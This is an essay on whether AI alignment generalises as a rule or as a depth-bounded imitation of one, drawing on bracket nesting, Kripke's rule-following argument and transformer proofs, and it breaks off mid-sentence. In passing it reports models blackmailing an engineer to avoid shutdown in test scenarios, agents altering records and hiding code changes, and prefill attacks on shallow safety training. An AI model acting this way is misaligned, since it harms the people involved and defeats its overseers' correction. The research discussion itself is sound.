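# Is Aligned Behaviour a Rule or a Depth-Limited Imitation of One?

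## What does it mean to follow a rule only up to a certain depth?

A computer system can give the right answer in every case its training covered without having learned the rule behind those answers. It may have learned something simpler that matches the rule in simple cases but gives different answers in complicated ones. Computer scientists study this difference with nested brackets, where "complicated" has an exact meaning. The same difference may exist in AI systems such as Claude and ChatGPT, whose developers train them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Their good conduct could come from principles that hold in any situation, or from habits that resemble those principles only in situations as fairly simple as those in their training.

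A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, leaves the model able to continue almost any document, whether the characters in it behave well or badly. Developers then do alignment fine-tuning, which is further training on examples or rewards that show how the model should behave. The examples and situations used in training are called the training data. Some developers also write a model specification, a document describing how the model should behave and why. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution. According to *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), the standard approach is to fine-tune on demonstrations that agree with the specification, such as conversations in which the model acts as intended.

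Demonstrations are finite, and any set of them fits more than one lesson. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately trivial case, a set of chat transcripts in which a model prefers cream cheese to Brie and has other similar tastes. The transcripts fit a general preference for affordable things, but they fit a preference for American things equally well, or just opinions about cheese with no wider value behind them. The same problem arises with moral examples. If the training data show a model declining to help with frauds, they fit both "do not help people deceive others" and "do not help when the request itself makes the harm plain". These rules lead to different behaviour only when someone splits a fraud into six requests that each look harmless.

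### Short lessons and long tasks

Developers have taught models good conduct largely in short conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the environments Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models to be harmless were chats with a user, without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but not for agents, which act on their own by running software or sending email. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic has since changed its training and reports large improvements on those tests. Its researchers then searched more widely through simulated deployments and still found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

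A case is in-distribution if it is the same kind of case as those in the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For a model whose alignment fine-tuning consists of exchanges of one message and one reply, another such exchange is roughly in-distribution. Li and colleagues use an out-of-distribution test. The model works as a company's email agent, learns from its context that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The context is long, the model has tools, nobody points out the temptation, and resisting it means accepting replacement. Because so much differs from training at once, a failure does not show that complexity is the cause. The model might do badly because the setting is unfamiliar, just as a bracket checker trained only on round brackets might do badly on square ones even without nesting.

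The tasks that models can carry out have grown much longer. The usual measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, often 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to an account of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

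METR's example of a long task is repairing a complex program, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Hours do not measure depth, and a long task can be morally simple. But in the repair task later steps depend on earlier ones, which is close to what depth means for brackets, and alignment tests have rarely involved this kind of dependence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that researchers have tried most alignment methods on tasks with a clear and fairly short endpoint. The survey also discusses two proposed remedies, splitting a long objective into parts and having the agent periodically reassess its course. It found no benchmark in the literature it cites that measures whether these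 remedies preserve an objective over hours or days.

### Layers and written steps

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines a transformer as a network that turns a string of symbols, called tokens, into a sequence of vectors, passes the sequence through L layers in turn, and converts the result into an output. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Within each layer, every position first gathers information from other positions, which is called self-attention, and then the layer transforms each position's vector separately. The developers fix L when they build the model, so a complicated question passes through the same number of layers as a simple one.

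One pass through the stack gives probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the stack again. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text before its answer, and each new token brings another pass. The model can thus take many more sequential steps than its layer count suggests. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which trains with rewards, to make "reasoning models" produce long chains of thought. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, note that such models perform better when they have a larger budget for these chains. Whether a fixed stack can represent a nesting rule at every depth has to be settled by mathematical proof.

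### Bracket strings and their depth

A Dyck string is a correctly nested string of brackets, and the Dyck language is the set of all such strings. For example, "([])" is a Dyck string. The string "([)]" has a closing bracket for every opening one, but it is incorrectly nested because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it does.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to check a string. The checker uses a stack, a memory that returns the most recently added item first. It reads from left to right and puts each opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top item and compares the types. The string is correct if every comparison succeeds, the stack is never empty when a closing bracket arrives, and nothing remains on it at the end.

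The depth at any point is the number of brackets then open:

depth after i symbols = (opening brackets among the first i) − (closing brackets among the first i)

The depth of a string is the largest number of brackets open at once. Dyck-(k,D) is the set of correctly nested strings with k types of bracket and depth at most D, and a stack with room for D items is enough to check any of them. The strings "()()()()" and "(((())))" both have eight symbols, but the first has depth 1 and the second has depth 4. A string of depth 1 can be a million symbols long, and the checker still never needs to store more than one bracket.

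Ordinary language has nesting too, as in "the rat that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped". Yao and colleagues cite linguistic studies which found that nesting in the middle of a sentence rarely goes more than three levels deep. A learner that learned from everyday sentences would rarely encounter a fourth level.

### A counter that sticks at three

With only one type of bracket, the checker can use a running count instead of a stack. The true counter starts at 0, adds 1 for "(" and subtracts 1 for ")". It rejects the string if the count ever falls below 0, and it accepts only if the count ends at 0. It is correct for every string, however deeply the brackets are nested.

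The capped counter works the same way, except that if the count is already 3 and another "(" arrives, the count stays at 3. This never happens on a string of depth 3 or less, so the two counters hold the same number after every symbol and return the same verdict, whether the string is correct or not. No amount of training data of depth 3 or less could distinguish them.

They part at depth 4. The string "(((())))" is correctly nested:

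| Symbol | ( | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | accept |
| Capped counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | reject |

The capped counter loses the fourth opening bracket, so the last closing bracket appears to have no partner. Removing that last bracket gives "(((()))", which is incorrect because one bracket never closes:

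| Symbol | ( | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | reject |
| Capped counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | accept |

This time the lost bracket cancels the missing one, and the capped counter accepts a faulty string.

The capped counter rejects every correctly nested string deeper than 3. Each opening bracket it fails to count leaves its count one lower than the true count, and since the true count ends at 0, the capped count must fall below 0 at some point. On incorrect strings, the capped counter is often right by luck. On "(((((", the true count ends at 5 and the capped count at 3, so both counters reject the string. A tester who went beyond depth 3 but tried only strings with many unclosed brackets would find no errors.

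A procedure other than the capped counter could also match the true counter on all the training data. It could count normally but reject any string as soon as four brackets are open at once, which would make it a perfect checker for Dyck-(1,3), the balanced strings of depth at most 3. It would wrongly reject "(((())))", which is balanced, but correctly reject "(((()))", which is missing a closing bracket.

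### The general definition

Let r be a rule, meaning a procedure that fixes the right answer for every input, however complex, and let h be some other procedure for the same inputs. Then h imitates r to depth D if

h(x) = r(x) for every input x of depth at most D,

and D is the largest number for which this is true. At least one input of depth D + 1 must then get a wrong answer from h, though many others may still get a right one. Such a procedure is a depth-bounded heuristic. The capped counter imitates the true counter to depth 3. For tasks other than brackets, depth is the number of nested steps that a solver must resolve, and anyone who uses the word has to say what counts as a step in the task at hand.

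A trained system's training depth is the greatest depth in its training data, and its extrapolation depth is the greatest depth at which it still gives the rule's answers. A learner trained on brackets up to depth 3 might end up with a counter that sticks at 3, one that sticks at 10, or one that never sticks. All three would score perfectly on the training data. Philosophers have questioned more radically whether any finite record of behaviour settles which rule someone is following. The practical problem does not depend on that doubt, since one well-chosen string of depth 4 exposes the counter that sticks at 3.

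"Shallow alignment" already has a different meaning in AI safety research. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase for safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. An attacker who forces the model to open with an agreeable phrase can then often get it to continue with harmful content. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still uses the phrase this way. Depth in this sense is distance into the reply, not how nested the situation is.

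### No rule, a different rule, or too few resources

A system that fails on deep cases may have no rule, may have a different rule, or may have the right rule and too little memory or time to carry it out. These explanations are easy to confuse, and they require different repairs.

A bracket checker with no rule might store every training string alongside its answer and guess at anything new. Kutasov and colleagues suggest something a little like this for Claude 4's blackmail. They hypothesize that where safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what pretraining made likely. It would then treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as an AI in such a story would. In one of their tests, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Acting as the story leads one to expect is still a rule of a sort, but on this account the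 safety training itself supplied no rule for the situation.

The capped counter has a different rule. It always gives the same definite answer to a given string, and extra memory would not change that answer, because stopping at 3 is part of the procedure. Likewise, if a model had learned to refuse only when the request itself makes the harm plain, more time to think would not make it refuse the fraud split into six pieces.

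A program that follows the rule but has limited memory can behave exactly like the capped counter. Suppose a programmer writes the true counter but gives it only two binary digits of storage, so it cannot count above 3 and does not record any further opening brackets. Its answers then match the capped counter's on every string. With a third digit, it is right up to depth 7, while the capped counter is still right only up to depth 3. No test at a fixed amount of memory can separate the two, so a tester has to change the memory and see whether the failures start at a different depth.

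For language models, the resources include the length of the chain of thought and the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Some failures on long tasks look like shortages of these resources. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes systems that compress their earlier context to save room and lose the safety constraints they received at the start. This happens because the compression is tuned to keep task-relevant information, and a constraint may not come up until the agent violates it. Restoring the lost text might be enough to fix such an agent. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a pilot study of more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, failures of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks lengthened. But memory shortages don't explain every failure. *The Horizon Gap* also discusses Vending-Bench, a test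 in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered, and the collapses showed no clear correlation with a full context window.

Repeating the same question gives another clue. Hägele and colleagues put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, a consistent lean towards a wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between attempts. They define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 when all the error is bias and 1 when all of it is variance. The capped counter would score 0 because its mistakes are consistent. Across multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the models they tested became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted, though larger reasoning budgets reduced the incoherence.

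That is some evidence against a clean cap, at least on those tasks, and the effect of the larger budgets fits a shortage of resources better. But it is far from decisive, because the study sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, which is not the same as depth, and we would also expect scatter between attempts from a system that has no rule and guesses.

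## Can finite behaviour show which rule a system follows?

A string of depth 4 exposes the counter that sticks at 3. But a counter that sticks at 4 would pass that test, and one that sticks at 1,000 would pass every test anyone is likely to run. For any finite list of strings, some capped counter gets them all right. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a general argument on the problem that finite behaviour fits more than one rule in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Scholars dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted the argument, and Kripke presented it only as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

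### Plus, quus and grue

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. In the argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out, a sceptic replies that the answer should have been 5, because until now the person used "plus" to mean a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

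x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum the person has done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 and that the person remembers their past perfectly, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. Such a fact would have to pick out plus rather than quus, and show why the person ought to answer 125, not only that they do. Kripke agrees that the quus hypothesis is wild. But if it is false, something must make it false, and he argues that none of about ten candidates does.

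Quus is a bounded heuristic for addition, where the bound is on the size of the numbers instead of on depth. An answer of "125" does not refute the sceptic, who can call it a slip or move the threshold higher.

Nelson Goodman had earlier posed a similar puzzle about prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines an object as "grue" if it is green before some specified time t and blue thereafter. If t is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions for January. Unlike Goodman's puzzle, Kripke's is about what makes an answer correct.

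Developers of a trained system mostly face Goodman's puzzle. They have already decided that "(((())))" is correctly nested, so the standard of correctness comes from outside the machine, but they don't know how the machine will answer. Kripke's puzzle returns when the machine answers wrongly, because the error could be a slip in carrying out the right rule or the result of following a different rule correctly.

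### What the system would do

The most discussed reply among philosophers appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. On this view, a person means addition by "plus" because, if asked, they would give the sum of any two numbers, including numbers they will never encounter.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before finishing reading them. A function that matches plus on manageable numbers and gives 5 on the rest therefore fits everything the person is disposed to do. A defender can say that the person would give the right sum if they had enough extra brain matter and a longer life. Kripke replies that nobody has any idea what such a person would do, and that they might go mad or start adding in a quus-like way.

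Simon Blackburn thought this was too quick. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there, so people may also have dispositions for situations they could never be in. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be the same glass there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. A person with such a brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we wouldn't conclude from this that the person has the makings of a world champion.

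Errors are a separate problem for the view that people's dispositions to answer determine which function they mean. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. This looks like a mistake, but on that view 28 is the correct value of some other function, which is the one the person means. In 2020, Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers that a clear-headed person gives in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who reliably gives sums might still mean a quus-like function and be computing it incorrectly, unless "normal" already presupposes that the person means plus.

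The finiteness of dispositions is less of an obstacle with a trained network, because developers can copy the network, run it on millions of inputs from the same starting state, and sometimes enlarge its memory. For the true counter with two binary digits of storage, adding a third digit gives a definite answer to the question about extra brain matter. But a language model given inputs far longer than any in its training may just produce nonsense, which is close to what Kripke feared for the person with the enlarged brain. Errors also remain a problem, because even a complete log of a network's outputs does not show which of them are mistakes.

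### The simplest rule that fits

Defining quus takes a threshold and a second clause that plus doesn't need. David Lewis thought this was enough to answer the sceptic, because adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while "quadding" them is not. Critics reply that people know what they mean by "plus" without first comparing hypotheses for simplicity. Boghossian also doubts that any single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

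Goodman had raised a different difficulty, that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue before t and green thereafter. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" looks contrived, because it means grue before t and bleen thereafter.

The complaint about self-knowledge hardly matters for a network, since developers need not rely on what it reports about its own rules. A network's architecture and input format play the part of a vocabulary, and the dependence on vocabulary matters a great deal because they are a large part of the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. For example, on a machine with two bits of storage, a counter that stops at 3 is easy to build, but one that keeps increasing forever is impossible.

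In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) measured this effect on addition problems. They fine-tuned small language models on sums of numbers with up to n digits, then tested them on numbers a few digits longer. The percentages are the share of answers with every digit right.

| Model | n | Up to n digits | n+1 or n+2 digits | n+3 or n+4 digits |
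|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

In the last row, the researchers gave the model an extra signal showing which column each digit belongs to. The signal contains nothing about carrying or how to add a column, but it raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to about a third. Barman and colleagues point out that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the numeral and whether it can add, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two. The models are also small by current standards. Still, the comparison between the two Qwen rows is hard to explain unless the form of the input affects which continuation a model learns most easily. "Do not help people deceive others" may be a short rule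 in English, but a given network may learn a different rule more easily.

### Correction by other people

In what he called a sceptical solution, Kripke concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands, and asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. They are entitled to when the person's answers agree with everyone else's often enough and the wrong answers look like ordinary slips. By this standard, a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth cannot make a mistake in any real sense, because he has nobody to disagree with and whatever seems right to him is right.

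Blackburn objects that communities are finite too. All the members could agree on every sum that any of them will ever do, and their agreement would still fit a quus-like function that differs from plus beyond those sums. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, two interpreters of Wittgenstein, doubt that a community is necessary. They think regular action over time makes a practice, and Crusoe could act regularly on his own.

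This reply might seem to suit language models, because alignment fine-tuning is largely correction by other people, but correction covers only the cases that someone has examined and can judge. Barman and colleagues add that a speaker is corrected continually, while a model under test is compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. They also argue that a community's practice settles which answer is correct without revealing what produced it. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-32B a written procedure for adding digit by digit and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 answers also had every step right. Faulty written steps do not prove that the model reached the sum by some other method, but a grader who saw only the sums would have had no reason to question the method.

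### Looking inside

Developers can read every weight in a network, but people cannot inspect each other's brains in this way to check whether they mean addition by "plus". Kripke considered the related argument that a calculator embodies addition in its machinery. He answered that any real machine is finite and can break down, and that only the designer's intentions determine which outputs count as breakdowns.

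Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what algorithm a network's weights carry out. In one standard test, researchers change an intermediate value in a proposed algorithm, make the matching change to the activity inside the network, and check whether the two still give the same output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied such tests to networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two different algorithms on it, and both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

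This ambiguity is mild because exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so the rival explanations agree on every answer and differ only about how the network reaches it. With brackets, two explanations might agree on every string up to depth 3 but predict different answers at depth 4.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious problem. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity can be arbitrarily complicated. In the paper's experiments, even untrained language models with random weights could be matched perfectly to an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence. Allowing only linear matchings, the simplest kind, prevents this but assumes that networks store information linearly. That assumption has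 held up fairly well so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks provide clear ones. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler matchings sufficed as training went on, which suggests that training builds structure that interpreters can find. But anyone who inspects a network still has to decide in advance which interpretations are too contrived to count, which is again a judgment about simplicity.

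*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Wittgenstein, that a rule of application exists only in use and that no study of parameters will reveal it. For practical purposes this goes too far. A programmer who opens the capped counter and finds the line that leaves the count at 3 can predict that it will fail at depth 4 before testing any string of that depth, then run one to check. A language model has billions of weights instead of such a line, but in principle they can supply the same kind of evidence. Neither the code nor the weights can show whether a limit like stopping at 3 was a bug or the intended design, so someone has to ask the programmer.

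### Competence and performance

Linguists face a version of this problem with human speakers. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which is what the speaker actually says and understands given limited memory and attention. The standard illustration is centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another:

"The rat that the cat that the dog that the boy that the girl liked owned chased caught escaped."

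Most readers lose track well before the end of the sentence. With pencil and paper, they can keep a stack like the bracket checker's, listing the nouns as they arrive and crossing off the latest one remaining at each verb: the girl liked, the boy owned, the dog chased, the cat caught, the rat escaped.

The usual limit of three levels of nesting, for which Yao and colleagues cite Fred Karlsson's 2007 study, applies to single sentences, and conversation and storytelling can nest more deeply. A linguist who had only a record of everyday sentences could write a grammar with a hard limit of three, and it would fit nearly all of them. The reason to prefer a grammar without the limit is that speakers can understand sentences they couldn't follow before once they have a pencil, which adds storage but, on the face of it, no new grammar.

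Barman and colleagues use a related distinction to interpret their addition results. If a model had the rule and lacked only memory or numerical precision, they would expect its accuracy to decline gradually on longer numbers, so they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it never learned the rule. Random slips at a constant rate per digit can't explain the collapse in Llama-3.2-1B, because its 94% accuracy within the training range would then imply about 90% at 17 digits, and the measured figure was about zero. But a resource limit can also cause sudden failure, as it does in the true counter that has only two binary digits of storage. The shape of the decline is therefore weaker evidence than what happens when the resource changes.

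### Adding memory or steps

The pencil suggests a test for machines. Keep the trained system as it is, change only its memory or the number of steps it may take, and measure its extrapolation depth each time. For the two counters with b binary digits of storage, where b is at least 2, the results would be:

true counter: extrapolation depth = 2^b − 1

capped counter: extrapolation depth = 3.

If correct behaviour extends further as resources grow, that favours a resource-limited rule-follower, which has the rule but lacks the resources to keep applying it. Otherwise, the result favours a depth-bounded heuristic. For a language model, the added resource could be a longer chain of thought, which later experiments have tried.

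A positive result never fully refutes the sceptic. A counter might use its extra storage properly up to depth 15 and then get stuck, and a tester who stopped at four digits would mistake it for a true counter. The test can still rule out particular caps. It also makes the remaining ones less plausible, because a cap that keeps rising as memory grows needs an increasingly peculiar explanation.

A negative result can mislead too, because a system may be unable to use extra room. A model that has never learned to work through long chains of thought may ramble when it has room for one, even if its weights contain the right rule. Before concluding that there is a cap, a tester should show that the system can use the extra room on another task of similar length.

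The aid may also supply the rule. A reader who has just seen how to cross off nouns may be following that instruction and not the grammar behind their ordinary speech. Or suppose the capped counter gets a sheet of paper and a routine that deletes adjacent pairs "()" until the string is shallow enough. The whole system can now handle "(((())))" and anything deeper, so it follows the rule even though the counter itself still can't count past 3. That may be enough for someone who deploys the whole system, as long as the paper remains available.

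Telling a system the rule is different from giving it more room, and it does not always help. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a list were positive. They told the model to assume the answer was yes, scan the list from left to right, and change its answer at the first exception. These instructions raised accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones.

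### Models that tie on the test

Quus is a philosopher's invention, but in machine learning, rivals to the intended rule occur in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Such a process may be able to produce a model that also does well on other kinds of data, but it has no way to select that model over the others.

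In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance details. On the standard test, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the standard test gave little indication of its rank on the pixelated one. In another experiment, two models for detecting eye disease, also differing only in seed, had nearly identical confidence patterns on images from the four types of camera used in training. Their patterns diverged on images from a fifth type that was new to both models.

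The spread between models matters because, if the training data had taught a single false lesson, all the models would have learned it and failed in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the data didn't determine what each model learned, so chance did. Researchers still use their approach, for example in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model from an underspecified process may also do well on unfamiliar data by chance. A bracket checker that passes at depth 4 might therefore have succeeded because of its random seed, and a second copy trained on the same strings with a different seed might fail.

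## Can a transformer represent a nesting rule at every depth?

Training can only select among the rules that a network can represent. If no setting of a transformer's weights could check brackets at every depth, every trained transformer would learn a depth-bounded heuristic, whatever its data and random seed. Researchers have proved that some kinds of transformer have this limit and that others do not. Both results assume a single pass through the layers, without a chain of thought, and a network that does not change with the length of the string.

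### Hard and soft attention

In self-attention, each position computes a score for every position it has access to. Real language models use soft attention, which averages information from all those positions, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Hard attention copies information only from the position with the highest score. It is easier to reason about and not too unrealistic, because the several attention units in each layer, called heads, often concentrate on one or a few positions in trained models.

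Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no hard-attention transformer can recognise the Dyck language, even with only one type of bracket. For any such network, the proof constructs strings that the network must misclassify. It fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they draw the highest attention scores in the first layer, which leaves each head there dependent on only a few of the other symbols. It then repeats this step for each later layer. In the end, the network's output depends on at most c of the unfixed symbols, where c does not grow with the length of the string.

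To apply this to brackets, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string "(" and the last fifth ")". After the proof fixes further symbols, about half the string is still free and can be filled so that the whole string balances. Flipping a free bracket that the network's verdict does not depend on then unbalances the string without changing the verdict, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings. The argument holds for any numerical precision and any size of weights.

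The proof relies on deeply nested strings. In a string of 1,000 symbols, 200 brackets are open before the free part begins, and the depth grows with the length of the string. The proof therefore does not settle whether a hard-attention network can handle strings of limited depth.

Hahn proved a weaker result for soft attention. Suppose the weights are fixed and the network's operations are smooth, meaning that a small change in an operation's input causes at most a proportionally small change in its output. Then changing any one symbol except the last in a string of length n moves the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. Now suppose the network has to predict the next symbol, and the bracket it needs to close is a "(" earlier in the string. Changing that "(" to "[" changes the right answer from ")" to "]", but in a long string the final vector hardly moves. The probability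 the network gives each closing bracket must therefore be almost the same in both cases, so it can't be confident and right in both.

Hahn measures the cost in cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the symbol that actually comes next. On long random strings with two types of bracket, the network's penalty exceeds a perfect predictor's by at least

P₀ × (1 − p) × log 2.

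Here P₀ is a lower bound on the chance that the string so far ends in a closing bracket with other brackets still open, 1 − p is the chance that another closing bracket follows, and log 2 is the penalty for giving the two bracket types equal probability.

A network could incur this penalty and still favour the right bracket every time, by giving it a probability of 50.1%. Hahn explains that proving a limit on accuracy as strong as the one for hard attention would settle a major open problem in computational complexity, so a proof may be far off. Both results also apply only to long enough strings. For any length limit N, some transformer handles every shorter string correctly, though the number of layers or heads, or the size of the weights, has to grow with N.

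### Cancelling brackets from the inside out

Yao and colleagues showed that limiting the depth removes the obstacle. Their first network uses hard attention and has D + 1 layers, and it recognises Dyck-(k,D) at any length. Each position stores its bracket's type, whether the bracket opens or closes, its place in the string as a fraction i/n, and two bits, "matched" and "error", which both start at 0. Each of the first D layers then does the following:

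1. Every opening bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on its right, and every closing bracket to the nearest unmatched one on its left.
2. If the two are an opening and a closing bracket of the same type, the layer sets "matched" to 1.
3. If they are an opening and a closing bracket of different types, it sets "error" to 1.
4. If both open or both close, it changes nothing.

To find the nearest unmatched bracket on the left, the network gives each earlier position j the score

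j/n − mⱼ,

where mⱼ is 1 if that bracket already has a match and 0 if not. Subtracting 1 pushes every matched bracket below every unmatched one, and among the unmatched ones the rightmost scores highest. The last layer accepts the string if every bracket has a match and no position has an error.

The string "([][])" has depth 2, so it needs three layers:

| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
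| After layer 1 | unmatched | matched | matched | matched | matched | unmatched |
| After layer 2 | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched | matched |
| Layer 3 | accept | | | | | |

In layer 1, the round opening bracket attends to the "[" beside it, but nothing happens because both are opening brackets. The two square pairs cancel in the same layer. In layer 2, the square brackets are ignored, so the two round brackets attend to each other and cancel. On "([)]", the "[" attends to the ")" beside it in layer 1 and records an error.

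Brackets side by side need no extra layers, because all the innermost pairs cancel at once, but each further level of nesting needs another layer. If the same three-layer network receives "((()))", two pairs cancel, but the outermost pair is still unmatched at the final check, so the network rejects a correctly nested string. It checks nesting perfectly up to depth 2, but is only a depth-bounded heuristic for nesting in general. A network with 60 layers could work this way down to depth 59, far deeper than everyday sentences go.

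### Finding the depth in one layer

The second network needs only two layers for any D. It uses soft attention, and its task is to generate strings, which means giving a reasonable probability to every symbol that may legally come next and very little to any other. To do this, it has to identify the opening bracket at the top of the stack.

The first layer gives equal weight to all the symbols so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. The average at position i is therefore

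dᵢ / i,

where dᵢ is the depth at that point. The division by i is a nuisance, because the same depth gives a different number at each position. Transformers normally include a step called layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and Yao and colleagues use it to remove the i. It turns the pair dᵢ/i and (D + 2 − dᵢ)/i into the sine and cosine of an angle

θ(d) = arctan( d / (D + 2 − d) ),

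so that every depth from 0 to D + 1 has its own angle.

In the second layer, position i attends to the position j with the highest value of

20D² × cos(θ(dᵢ) − θ(dⱼ)) + j/n + 2oⱼ,

where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The cosine is 1 when the depths are equal, and the factor 20D² makes any difference in depth cost more than the other two terms can make up. The winner is therefore the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

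The latest opening bracket at the current depth must still be open. If it had closed, the depth would have fallen below its current value, and only a later opening bracket could have raised it again. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1. The "[" raised the depth to 2, so the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is the "(", and the next closing bracket has to be ")".

The number of layers no longer limits the depth, but the weights still do, because they contain D. Yao and colleagues also describe a two-layer version that removes this limit by taking the string's length n as an extra input and using it in place of D. This version can generate correctly nested strings of any depth. It does not contradict Hahn, whose proof for soft attention assumes that no operation can magnify small differences without limit, but layer normalization can magnify a difference of size 1/n by a factor of about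 n. Yao and colleagues warn that networks may not learn this version well in practice.

### Precision and memory

Both networks need numbers with about log n binary digits for a string of length n. With fewer, a vector of fixed size could not give each of the n positions a different label. The requirement is modest, since twenty digits can number a million positions. Yao and colleagues prove that a hard-attention network whose precision grows more slowly than log n cannot recognise even Dyck-(k,2). A fixed-precision network of this kind can therefore fail on a very long string of depth 2, and a tester who saw only that failure might wrongly blame the nesting.

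A recurrent network, the older type of design for processing text, reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. To generate Dyck-(k,D), that memory has to hold the whole stack. John Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020 that this takes an amount of memory proportional to

D log k,

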